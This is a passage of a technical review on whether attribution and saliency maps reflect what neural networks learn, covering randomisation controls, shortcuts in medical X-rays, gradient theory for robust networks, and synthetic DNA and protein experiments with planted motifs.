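Some attribution methods produce maps that partly copy the input. In a linear model with the output w·x, the input gradient is w and integrated gradients are (x − x′)w, where x′ is the baseline. If the weights are random, the gradient map is noise, but the integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the image. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero, so the map of a white handwritten digit on a black background can only highlight the digit. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray as a pale patch in a dark lung, so multiplying by brightness tends to raise the patch's scores whatever the network has learned.

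Guided Backprop follows the gradient back through the network and sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie and colleagues found that this procedure partly recovers the input image.

LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate the importance of whole patches of an image, take the outlines of the patches from the image itself. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that on two networks, the shapes in these methods' maps before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86, although the ranking of pixels by importance changed a lot.

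A network's architecture can also produce edges in a map without any training. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the filter's weights and adds up the results. For example, a row of pixels might be dark (0.1) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and the filter might have the arbitrary weights 1, −2 and 0.5. The filter gives −0.05 over dark pixels and −0.5 over bright ones, and a ReLU sets both to zero. The result is positive only where the filter covers two dark pixels and one bright one, which gives 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.4. The gradient of the summed output is therefore non-zero only at these three pixels, which are at the boundary.

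Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, and suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly. Their formula also implies that, with random weights, gradients will usually be smaller at the border than in the interior, because an interior pixel affects the filter's output at nine positions and a corner pixel at only four. This would add to the centre bias that photographs already have.

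Smoothing turns random values into blobs. If Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid contains only noise, enlarging it to 224 × 224 pixels spreads each value over an area at least 16 pixels wide. The resulting blobs look like deliberate highlights, and in an X-ray they may be about the size of a lesion. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, also gives cleaner maps. People seem to like smooth maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that smoothing a network's internal grids during adversarial training made its maps more stable, and that people rated those maps higher. Human ratings of a map cannot show whether the network has learned the right concept.

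Smooth maps can also score as similar when they highlight different areas. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network for medical images that produces its own attribution map. After randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10. Cosine similarity is misleading here because no value is negative. Two unrelated maps with the same mean m and standard deviation s have a cosine similarity of about m² / (m² + s²). If s is a fifth of m, the similarity is about 0.96.

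### Shortcuts inside the marked region

A faithful map from a properly trained network can also mislead, because it shows where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. Zech and colleagues found traces of the scanner across most of the X-ray. If a network relied on those traces, its map could still score well against a radiologist's outline. Randomising the weights or shuffling the labels would not expose the problem, because the network did learn to use the highlighted pixels.

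Larger objects can cause the same confusion. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also lists chest drains as a shortcut. A drain often ends in the pocket of air that a radiologist would outline, so the attribution map of a network that had learned to find drains could still match the outline.

Even if a network's attribution map moves onto the region experts marked, this does not show which parts of the image the network uses. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. They did not use the radiologists' outlines to train either version.

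| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Agreement with the radiologists clearly rose. The last three rows measure faithfulness by adding or removing pixels in order of their scores and tracking the network's output. One improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, so they don't clearly show that the new maps better reflect what the network uses. Akter and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, for example from the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, the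 ordinary network was 94.9% accurate, although its map peaked inside the tumour in only 7.1% of images.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Maps are most useful if they can reveal a shortcut that people have not thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding artificial shortcuts to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For instance, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group had a hospital tag.

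To confirm that a network used a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as faulty if this changed its answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They then made maps of tagged images for both kinds of network, and used SSIM to compare these with an ideal map that marks only the tag.

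| Images and attribution method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hand X-rays, Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they were often almost as similar to the ideal map when it did not. For dogs, the input gradient was even more similar for the network that ignored the tag. Some of this similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both maps. Still, someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network was using it. The maps did poorly at showing when networks relied on the blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the maps of networks that did so scored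 only 0.13 to 0.21 for similarity to the ideal map.

An engineer who does not suspect the tag may test only images without one, where the map has no tag to highlight. On untagged hand X-rays, the input-gradient maps of faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37. The maps differed, but an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison. Separately trained networks can also give different maps for harmless reasons.

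Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty network, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network, and the median was still 3 when the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only warned participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-chosen concept affects the output, rejected the network, with a median of 2.

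*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that instead search a whole dataset for groups of images with unusual maps or unusual activity inside the network. A person then only has to decide whether the feature these images share is medically relevant, without having to guess it in advance.

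### Controls before crediting a network with a concept

A study should make the same maps with an untrained network of the same layout, and score both sets against the expert's marking:

gain from training = agreement(trained) − agreement(untrained)

Only the gain over an untrained network can be evidence of learning. Random weights vary, so measuring that gain takes several untrained networks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses five sets of random weights to test maps for weather-forecasting models. It compares the trained model's map with the random model's, and compares both with the raw input, which helps reveal whether a method is redrawing the input. The control is also useful beyond attribution maps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside language models,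 and found surprisingly similar interpretability scores for trained and random models.

A network trained on shuffled labels is in one respect a stricter control than an untrained network, because it may have learned to pick out edges and textures. It cannot have learned which of them indicate the disease, so if its maps match the radiologist's outlines as well as the properly trained network's maps do, the agreement does not come from having learned to recognise the disease.

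A network's maps should score higher than maps made without a network, such as the output of an edge detector, the brightness of the image, or the average of the experts' markings for other images. The test images should also contain something besides the concept that a network could plausibly highlight. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments suggest that otherwise even a good attribution method will not separate a trained network from an untrained one.

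Researchers can look for shortcuts inside or outside the marked region by removing the concept and checking how the prediction changes. If a network relies on the cloudy patch in a lung, its pneumonia score should fall when the patch is removed, and fall less when an equally large area elsewhere is removed. But blanking out a region also removes any scanner texture in it. A more precise test changes the patch and leaves everything else alone. *RoentMod* describes methods that edit X-rays this way with generative models, including one that confines the changes to an area drawn by a person.

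Hiding the clinically relevant region of an image can show that a network does not need it, even when the attribution map highlights it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid this region in chest X-rays given to networks trained on whole images. The networks still performed well, and better than when given only that region.

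## What theory predicts about accuracy, robustness and gradients

Test accuracy depends only on a network's outputs for realistic inputs. The input gradient depends on how the output would change if each input value changed slightly, and most such changes produce inputs that never occur, which the test set doesn't cover. Two networks can therefore give the same answer on every realistic input and have very different gradient maps.

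### Accuracy leaves the gradient open

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so a gradient map exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look almost irrelevant in the map.

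Realistic images obey constraints too. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, for instance, so realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, known as the data manifold. Suppose the manifold has d dimensions and the whole space has D. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier with the same outputs everywhere on the manifold and a gradient map close to the target:

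mean squared error ≤ d / D

The scores here lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, so if d is 128, the error is at most 0.04.

The bank altered its model on purpose, but ordinary training can also leave arbitrary gradients. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies a network with one hidden layer whose training data lie in a linear subspace. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights, so the part of the weights at right angles to the data keeps the random values it had before training. If half the neurons respond to an input and 90% of directions are at right angles to the data, the resulting random part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least 0.47, however accurate the network becomes. Starting from smaller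 random weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces it. Real images only roughly fit the assumption that the data lie in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variation.

Out-of-distribution accuracy does not determine a model's gradients either. X-rays from a new hospital are also realistic inputs, and a term added to the model can be zero on them too.

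### A correction for DNA

For DNA, the constraint is known exactly. A network that reads DNA receives four numbers for each position, one each for A, C, G and T. The number is 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so the four always add up to 1. The network could include a term k × (A + C + G + T − 1), which is zero for every real sequence but adds k to all four gradient values. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the mean of the four gradient values at each position.

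In an invented example, the letter at one position is C and the mean of the four gradient values is 0.6:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After subtracting the mean | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The score for the C falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The predicted effect of replacing it with an A is −0.4 in both rows, so the correction removes only the part of the scores that has no bearing on substitutions. If all four values at another position were 0.6, that position would look important before the correction but score zero afterwards, which is right because no letter there is better than any other.

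Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle at which gradients point away from the realistic part of the space. This angle is 73° in the example. In their networks, about 5–15% of the positions in each map had an angle above 60°, and 20–40% above 30°. Networks that started from larger random weights had more of this noise, as the theory of Melamed and colleagues would suggest. On synthetic sequences with planted motifs, the correction consistently brought maps closer to the right answer, but it doesn't help with other sources of noise. Methods that swap one letter at a time and rerun the network don't need the correction, because they never leave the set of real sequences.

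### Accurate outputs with inaccurate slopes

The gradient can also be wrong along the data manifold. If a network's output contains a small ripple, sin(nx)/n, the ripple's height shrinks towards zero as n grows, but its slope, cos(nx), still reaches 1. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves that with such ripples a classifier's probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the true ones while its gradient stays wrong.

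They simulated this with 50 inputs, of which only the first affected the label. When n rose from 10 to 1,000, the error in the probabilities (measured by KL divergence) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a taller ripple, of height 1/√n, the error in the probabilities fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300. The ripple ran along the one relevant input, so an attribution map would still have highlighted that input. A ripple along any of the other 49 could have given an irrelevant input a large score with as little harm to accuracy.

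Sahu and colleagues also prove that a smooth classifier's gradient approaches that of the true probabilities as its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Smooth here means that the classifier's slope and curvature stay within limits that the true probabilities also obey. If the error in the probabilities is ε², the mean squared gradient error is at most of order dε, where d is the number of inputs. Reducing this bound tenfold therefore requires about a hundredfold reduction in the error in the probabilities, and they show that no better rate is possible. They note, however, that typical deep networks may not meet some of their conditions.

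A speckled attribution map may therefore accurately reflect a network whose output changes sharply with small changes in the input. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) shows mathematically that, for images, where nearby pixels are strongly correlated, a network that relies more on fine, high-frequency detail has a noisier input gradient.

### Why robustness favours a few clear features

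Adversarial robustness constrains the gradient more tightly than accuracy does, because an attacker may move the input off the data manifold. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of data to work out which features a robust classifier can use. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other features is a weak one, a random number with mean ηy and variance 1. If η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time.

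Averaging 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations. But an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, a small change compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. This moves the mean of the average to −0.03y, so the prediction is nearly always wrong. The same shift barely affects x₁, whose values are 1 and −1.

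| Rule | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.0001 on each weak feature, 0 on x₁ |
| Use x₁ alone | 95% | 95% | 1 on x₁, 0 on the rest |

The robust rule is less accurate and has the simpler map. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the trade-off on these data. A classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, so one that is ordinarily right 99% of the time is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

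The most accurate rule does use x₁. By Bayes' theorem, it predicts the sign of 2.94 times x₁ plus 0.06 times the sum of the weak features. Its gradient on x₁ is 49 times as large as on any weak feature, so if an expert marked x₁, the gradient map would score a hit in the pointing game. But x₁ would account for only 0.5% of the map's total, because there are 10,000 weak features. Whether the rule agrees with this expert therefore depends on the agreement score used.

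A short calculation shows why adversarial training concentrates the gradient. If the score is linear with weights w, an attacker who can move each input by ε can lower the score for the correct label by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

Both rules in the table have weights that add up to 1, so both lose 0.06. This is more than the averaging rule's typical score of 0.03 but much less than the other rule's score of 1. Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, a penalty known in statistics for setting small weights to exactly zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar penalty for neural networks and uses it to explain why their gradient maps become sparse, with high values on few pixels. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also found sparser maps after adversarial training. Sparse maps do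 not necessarily match experts better. If a tumour is large, a map that highlights a few pixels inside it passes the pointing game but has a low intersection over union.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study data on which a model can be robust without giving up accuracy, unlike the data of Tsipras and colleagues. In each image, a few patches contain a strong feature, such as a cat's ear, and many more contain a weak feature that looks like noise to people. Either type is enough to classify the images. Li and Li prove that a two-layer network learns mainly the weak features in standard training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the strong ones. The proof assumes that the attack is about as large as the weak features and much smaller than the strong ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests a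 similar mechanism, in which the training loss rises if an attacker can flip even one feature, so the network can lower its loss by dropping the features that are easy to flip.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks that ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, should be closer to human vision. But in these models, a feature only has to be large compared with the attack to count as robust. The metal token on an X-ray is bright and sharp, so it fits that definition better than the often faint patch that pneumonia leaves in the lung. If the token predicts the label, adversarial training could make a network rely on it more and move the attribution map away from the lung.

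### Why robust gradients resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer another explanation of why the gradient maps of robust networks look clearer to people. They begin with a linear classifier that predicts the sign of the score ⟨x, z⟩, which is the sum of the products xᵢzᵢ. To flip the prediction, an attacker must add a change e that cancels this score. A change of a given length has the most effect if it points along z, and it then shifts the score by ‖e‖ × ‖z‖. The shortest change that reaches the decision boundary therefore has length

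ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between x and z. Since z is also the gradient, the formula has two meanings. It gives the distance to the decision boundary, and it measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image. The distance is greatest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image or of its negative.

For example, a two-pixel X-ray, x = (3, 4), might show a disease in the first pixel and healthy bone in the second. If a classifier's gradient is (1, 0), its decision boundary is 3 away from the image. If the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which is proportional to the image, the boundary is 5 away, so the second classifier is more robust. Its gradient map also looks more like the X-ray, but an expert would prefer the first classifier's map because it highlights only the disease.

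Deep networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Their neurons add constants, called biases, which contribute to the score but not to the alignment. When there are many classes, the prediction can also switch to whichever rival class is closest, so the distance depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, while a map usually shows the gradient of one. The gradient also changes between the input and the boundary. Etmann and colleagues derive upper bounds on an approximate distance that include such error terms, and the bounds barely constrain the distance when those terms are large.

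To test how well the relationship holds, they trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on ImageNet photographs, varying a penalty that makes networks more robust. In both sets, networks with a larger median distance to the decision boundary generally had a higher median alignment, although for digits the alignment levelled off. Within a single digit network, images farther from the boundary also had better-aligned gradients. Within a single ImageNet network, they saw no correlation, so the robustness of one prediction on a photograph doesn't indicate how well aligned its gradient is.

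They warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Rescaling the colours changes alignment, and alignment can miss evidence in black areas, where the pixel values are zero. They still expect that maps usually become easier to interpret when alignment rises in the regions that distinguish the classes. Their theorems don't prove this, and the untrained networks show that a map can resemble the input even when the network hasn't learned the concept.

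### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect robustness to the data manifold. Any small change to an image has a part along the manifold, which leads to another realistic image, and a part at right angles to it, which does not. The gradient divides in the same way. For tiny random noise u, the output of a network f changes by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The same calculation for the off-manifold part gives σ²‖∇f_off‖², so

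effect of off-manifold noise / effect of all noise = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If a network is much less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise in general, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold. Such a network has little of the arbitrary off-manifold gradient that the bank exploited.

They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the data arise. They divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, such as a background that carries none. Since a classifier's probabilities are undefined off the manifold, they spread the data slightly beyond it. The gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier is then

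∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

where p(x | j) is the probability density of the image x within class j. If the background is equally likely in every class, they argue, it contributes the same vector v to each ∇ log p(x | j). The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so the background's share of the whole gradient is v − v = 0. On this argument, the gradient of a perfect classifier falls only on the signal.

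Real networks are not perfect classifiers, but Srinivas and colleagues expect robust training to have a similar effect. Training that penalises large gradients acts on both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts. It should shrink the off-manifold part first, because doing so doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell realistic images of different classes apart. They support this with experiments but acknowledge they have no rigorous proof.

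They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, here with 128 dimensions. The results fell into three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Noisy |
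| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Clearest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less clear again |

If this pattern holds generally, agreement with people should rise and then fall as robustness increases. A study comparing only one robust network with one ordinary network could miss the peak.

Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal gradient for photographs, so they judged the maps against a stand-in. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates images, to estimate the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data, and measured how similar each gradient looked to that estimate. The comparison includes the background, which should be absent from the Bayes-optimal gradient, so a high score shows that a gradient has the structure of a natural image but not that it isolates the signal.

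They also tested the signal more directly, using a design by Shah and colleagues. They placed the letter A above or below a handwritten digit and trained networks to name the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network. Because the letter was always an A and was unrelated to the label, it was easier to ignore than most real backgrounds.

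### When the signal is not the expert's concept

In this theory, the signal is whatever helps predict the label in the data, including shortcuts. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for an image from Mount Sinai as for one from the NIH. The Bayes-optimal classifier for those two hospitals would use that difference, so its gradient would fall partly on the traces that identify the hospital. It would have the highest possible test accuracy, but its map would not match a radiologist's outline. If the hospitals had equal prevalence, the traces would not help an optimal classifier. The theory therefore supports a match with the expert's concept only if the shortcut does not help predict the label in the data.

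Even without a shortcut, the best classifier may need a feature that an expert would not mark. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η, where y is the label and η is a random disturbance. On its own, x₂ does not help predict y, but x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the perfect classifier has the gradient (1, −1) and gives both features scores of the same size. In an X-ray, x₁ might be the brightness of a lung patch, which depends on both the disease and the exposure, and x₂ the brightness of the shoulder, which depends only on the exposure. A good network would compare the two, so a faithful map would highlight the shoulder, which no radiologist would outline.

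The example also shows a gap in the cancellation argument of Srinivas and colleagues. By their definition x₂ is a distractor, because it has the same distribution in every class, yet its gradient is not zero. The background's contribution cancels only if the background is also unrelated to the signal within each class. In a more general version of the example, x₁ and x₂ contain separate disturbances with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The optimal weights are then 0.70 and −0.71, so x₂, the useless feature, gets the slightly larger score.

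Wilming and colleagues consider such a score a mistake, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. For linear models, they prefer to multiply the weights by the covariance of the inputs, which gives x₂ a score of zero. Someone checking what a network uses, however, would want to see x₂ in the map. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists other popular attribution methods that highlight suppressors, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the problem extends beyond linear models.

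There is also evidence that robust networks remain far from human perception. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly altered random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, they spanned about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had fewer dimensions. But even the most robust networks confidently classified vast numbers of images that no person would recognise, and only the few classes with the fewest dimensions showed signs of matching human perception. Standard robustness tests examine small changes around real images, so a network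 can do well on them and still differ greatly from people in what it classifies as a cat.

Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal. Neither they nor Etmann and colleagues compared gradients with an expert's marking. Their theory would predict agreement with a radiologist's outline only if the outline contained everything in the X-ray that helps predict the disease, including any healthy area that a good network uses for comparison.

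## Experiments on synthetic DNA and molecules where the right answer is known

When an attribution map disagrees with a radiologist's outline, either one may be wrong. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by generating data in which they plant the features that determine the label and leave the rest of the input random, so they know which parts matter. DNA suits this design because random sequences are easy to generate and biologists have catalogued many protein-binding motifs.

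The results give little support for choosing a network by test accuracy alone. Networks with almost the same accuracy often produce attribution maps of very different quality. But in a few experiments where accuracy differed more, the more accurate network also had better maps.

### Planting motifs in random DNA

Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters, with A, C, G and T equally likely at each position. They replaced some of the letters with motifs. A motif is a table of the probability of each letter at each position, so two planted copies may differ slightly. Positive sequences received three to five motifs belonging to five chosen proteins. Negative sequences received motifs from a much larger pool, so they were unlikely to contain the same combination.

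Koo and Ploenzke trained networks on 70% of the sequences and measured test accuracy on another 20%. They gave the networks the sequences and labels, and used the positions of the motifs only afterwards, to score the attribution maps. They treated each map as a classifier of planted and background letters and calculated its AUC. Each network therefore has one AUC for its predictions and another for its maps, which makes it possible to check whether networks with a higher prediction AUC also have a higher map AUC.

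Known answers are especially useful for DNA because people cannot look at 1,000 letters of it and see which ones should matter. Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022) make this point in *seqgra* by contrasting DNA with a photograph of a cat, where anyone can tell which part is the cat.

### Deeper networks and fragments of motifs

*Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (Koo, Qian and colleagues, 2019) found that deeper networks generalised better on synthetic DNA but attribution methods recovered less interpretable patterns from them, the reverse of what many researchers expect.

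A likely reason is that deep networks build motifs out of fragments. After the first-layer filters scan the sequence, a pooling step keeps only the highest value in each window. If the window is 50 letters wide, pooling discards the arrangement of the fragments inside it, so a single filter has to recognise the whole motif. If the window is two letters wide, later layers can still combine the fragments. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, found that networks designed to combine fragments tend to learn partial motifs in the first layer, while those that cannot tend to learn whole motifs there.

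Fragments of a motif often occur by chance in random DNA. The six-letter sequence CAGATG, the core of one real motif, should start at about one position in 4,096, while its first half, CAG, should start at one in 64, or about three times in a 200-letter sequence. A filter that detects CAG therefore responds to many chance matches, which later layers have to discount. They may do this well enough for the model to predict accurately and still leave traces of those matches in the gradient.

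Koo and Ploenzke compared a shallow network, which had 19-letter filters and a wide pooling window, with a deeper one, which had seven-letter filters and five hidden layers. The deeper network was slightly more accurate. With most settings, the shallow network's maps had a slightly higher AUC, but the deeper network's maps had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve. These mixed results are weaker evidence of a trade-off than the 2019 finding.

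The clearest counterexample to the usual expectation came from changing the activation function, which converts a filter's total into its output. With a sigmoid function, which outputs values between 0 and 1, the deeper network still predicted well compared with the shallow one, but its attribution maps were much worse on both scores.

### An exponential first layer

Koo and Ploenzke replaced the usual ReLU in the first layer with the exponential function, eˣ. If a filter's total is 1 over background letters and 5 over a motif, the ReLU's output is five times as large over the motif, while the exponential's is about 55 times as large (148 against 2.7).

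The proposed explanation is that later ReLU layers can correct for a little background noise from an ordinary first layer, so training does not need to remove it. An exponential first layer would amplify the same noise too much for later layers to correct, so the network can predict well only if its first-layer filters suppress the background.

In a deep network with an exponential first layer, about 95% of the filters significantly matched a planted motif. The exponential layer also gave the best gradient maps for both the shallow and the deeper network. It helped with three other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and reruns the network.

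Koo and Ploenzke confirmed that the shape of the activation function mattered. When they shifted and stretched the ReLU, the sigmoid and a third function to resemble an exponential over the relevant range, the maps improved. When they made the exponential resemble a ReLU, its maps got worse. Putting an exponential in the first layer of an ordinary ReLU network changed accuracy little, so the better maps did not come from better generalisation.

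### Noise, penalties and adversarial training

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its data. Koo, Qian and colleagues reported that regularisation, random noise in the training data and adversarial training significantly improved attribution maps, especially with smaller datasets. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, also varied regularisation on synthetic DNA. They found that better generalisation did not imply better gradient maps, but they saw no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularisation could produce both high accuracy and good maps, as more sophisticated techniques could.

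A larger experiment followed in 2022. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, trained 390 networks on a similar task and kept the 327 with a test AUC of at least 0.97. They scored the gradient maps with a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = (average score of planted letters) / (average of the ten highest background scores)

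The denominator contains only the worst false alarms because a biologist would be most likely to mistake those for a discovery. A ratio of 1 means that the average planted letter scores as high as these false alarms.

The table shows the averages for networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network. Mixup trains a network on blends of two sequences and their labels. The penalty limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

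| Training | Test AUC, ReLU | Ratio, ReLU | Test AUC, exponential | Ratio, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.974 | 0.78 | 0.976 | 1.72 |
| Noise in the input | 0.982 | 0.94 | 0.980 | 2.49 |
| Noise in hidden layers too | 0.976 | 0.83 | 0.976 | 2.00 |
| Mixup | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.976 | 1.93 |
| Mixup in hidden layers too | 0.977 | 0.60 | 0.977 | 1.51 |
| Penalty on amplification | 0.983 | 1.57 | 0.983 | 1.78 |
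| Adversarial | 0.973 | 0.47 | 0.977 | 1.15 |

The exponential first layer raised the ratio with every kind of training, with or without batch normalisation. Across all 13 exponential-ReLU pairs, the mean ratio was 2.10 for the exponential and 0.99 for the ReLU, while the mean test AUC was 0.978 for both. Input noise and the penalty improved both accuracy and the maps in this table. Mixup in the hidden layers slightly improved accuracy but made the maps worse.

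Adversarial training produced the lowest ratios, which conflicts with the 2019 finding. Dataset size may explain the difference, since the benefit in 2019 was greatest for small datasets and this task had about 14,000 training sequences. The attack may also have suited the task badly. It could change each of the four numbers that represent a letter by 0.05, and from the 21st pass through the data the networks trained only on attacked sequences. Motifs vary from copy to copy, and adversarial training may have suppressed their weaker letters along with the noise.

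Adversarial training did much better on synthetic proteins. In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues generated chains of 40 amino acids. In one of their three tasks, a chain was positive if it contained a run of at least six amino acids from a certain group. Every chain, positive or negative, also contained a decoy stretch in which amino acids from that group alternated with others, so the decoy did not reveal the label. They required near-perfect accuracy from each network and checked that removing the decoys did not change its performance. The networks had therefore learned not to rely on the decoys, so a faithful attribution map should not highlight them.

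Their score is the share of the k highest-scoring positions that lie inside the planted run, where k is the run's length. For a run of six, the chance level is 6/40, or 0.15. The table gives the range over the three tasks for a convolutional network.

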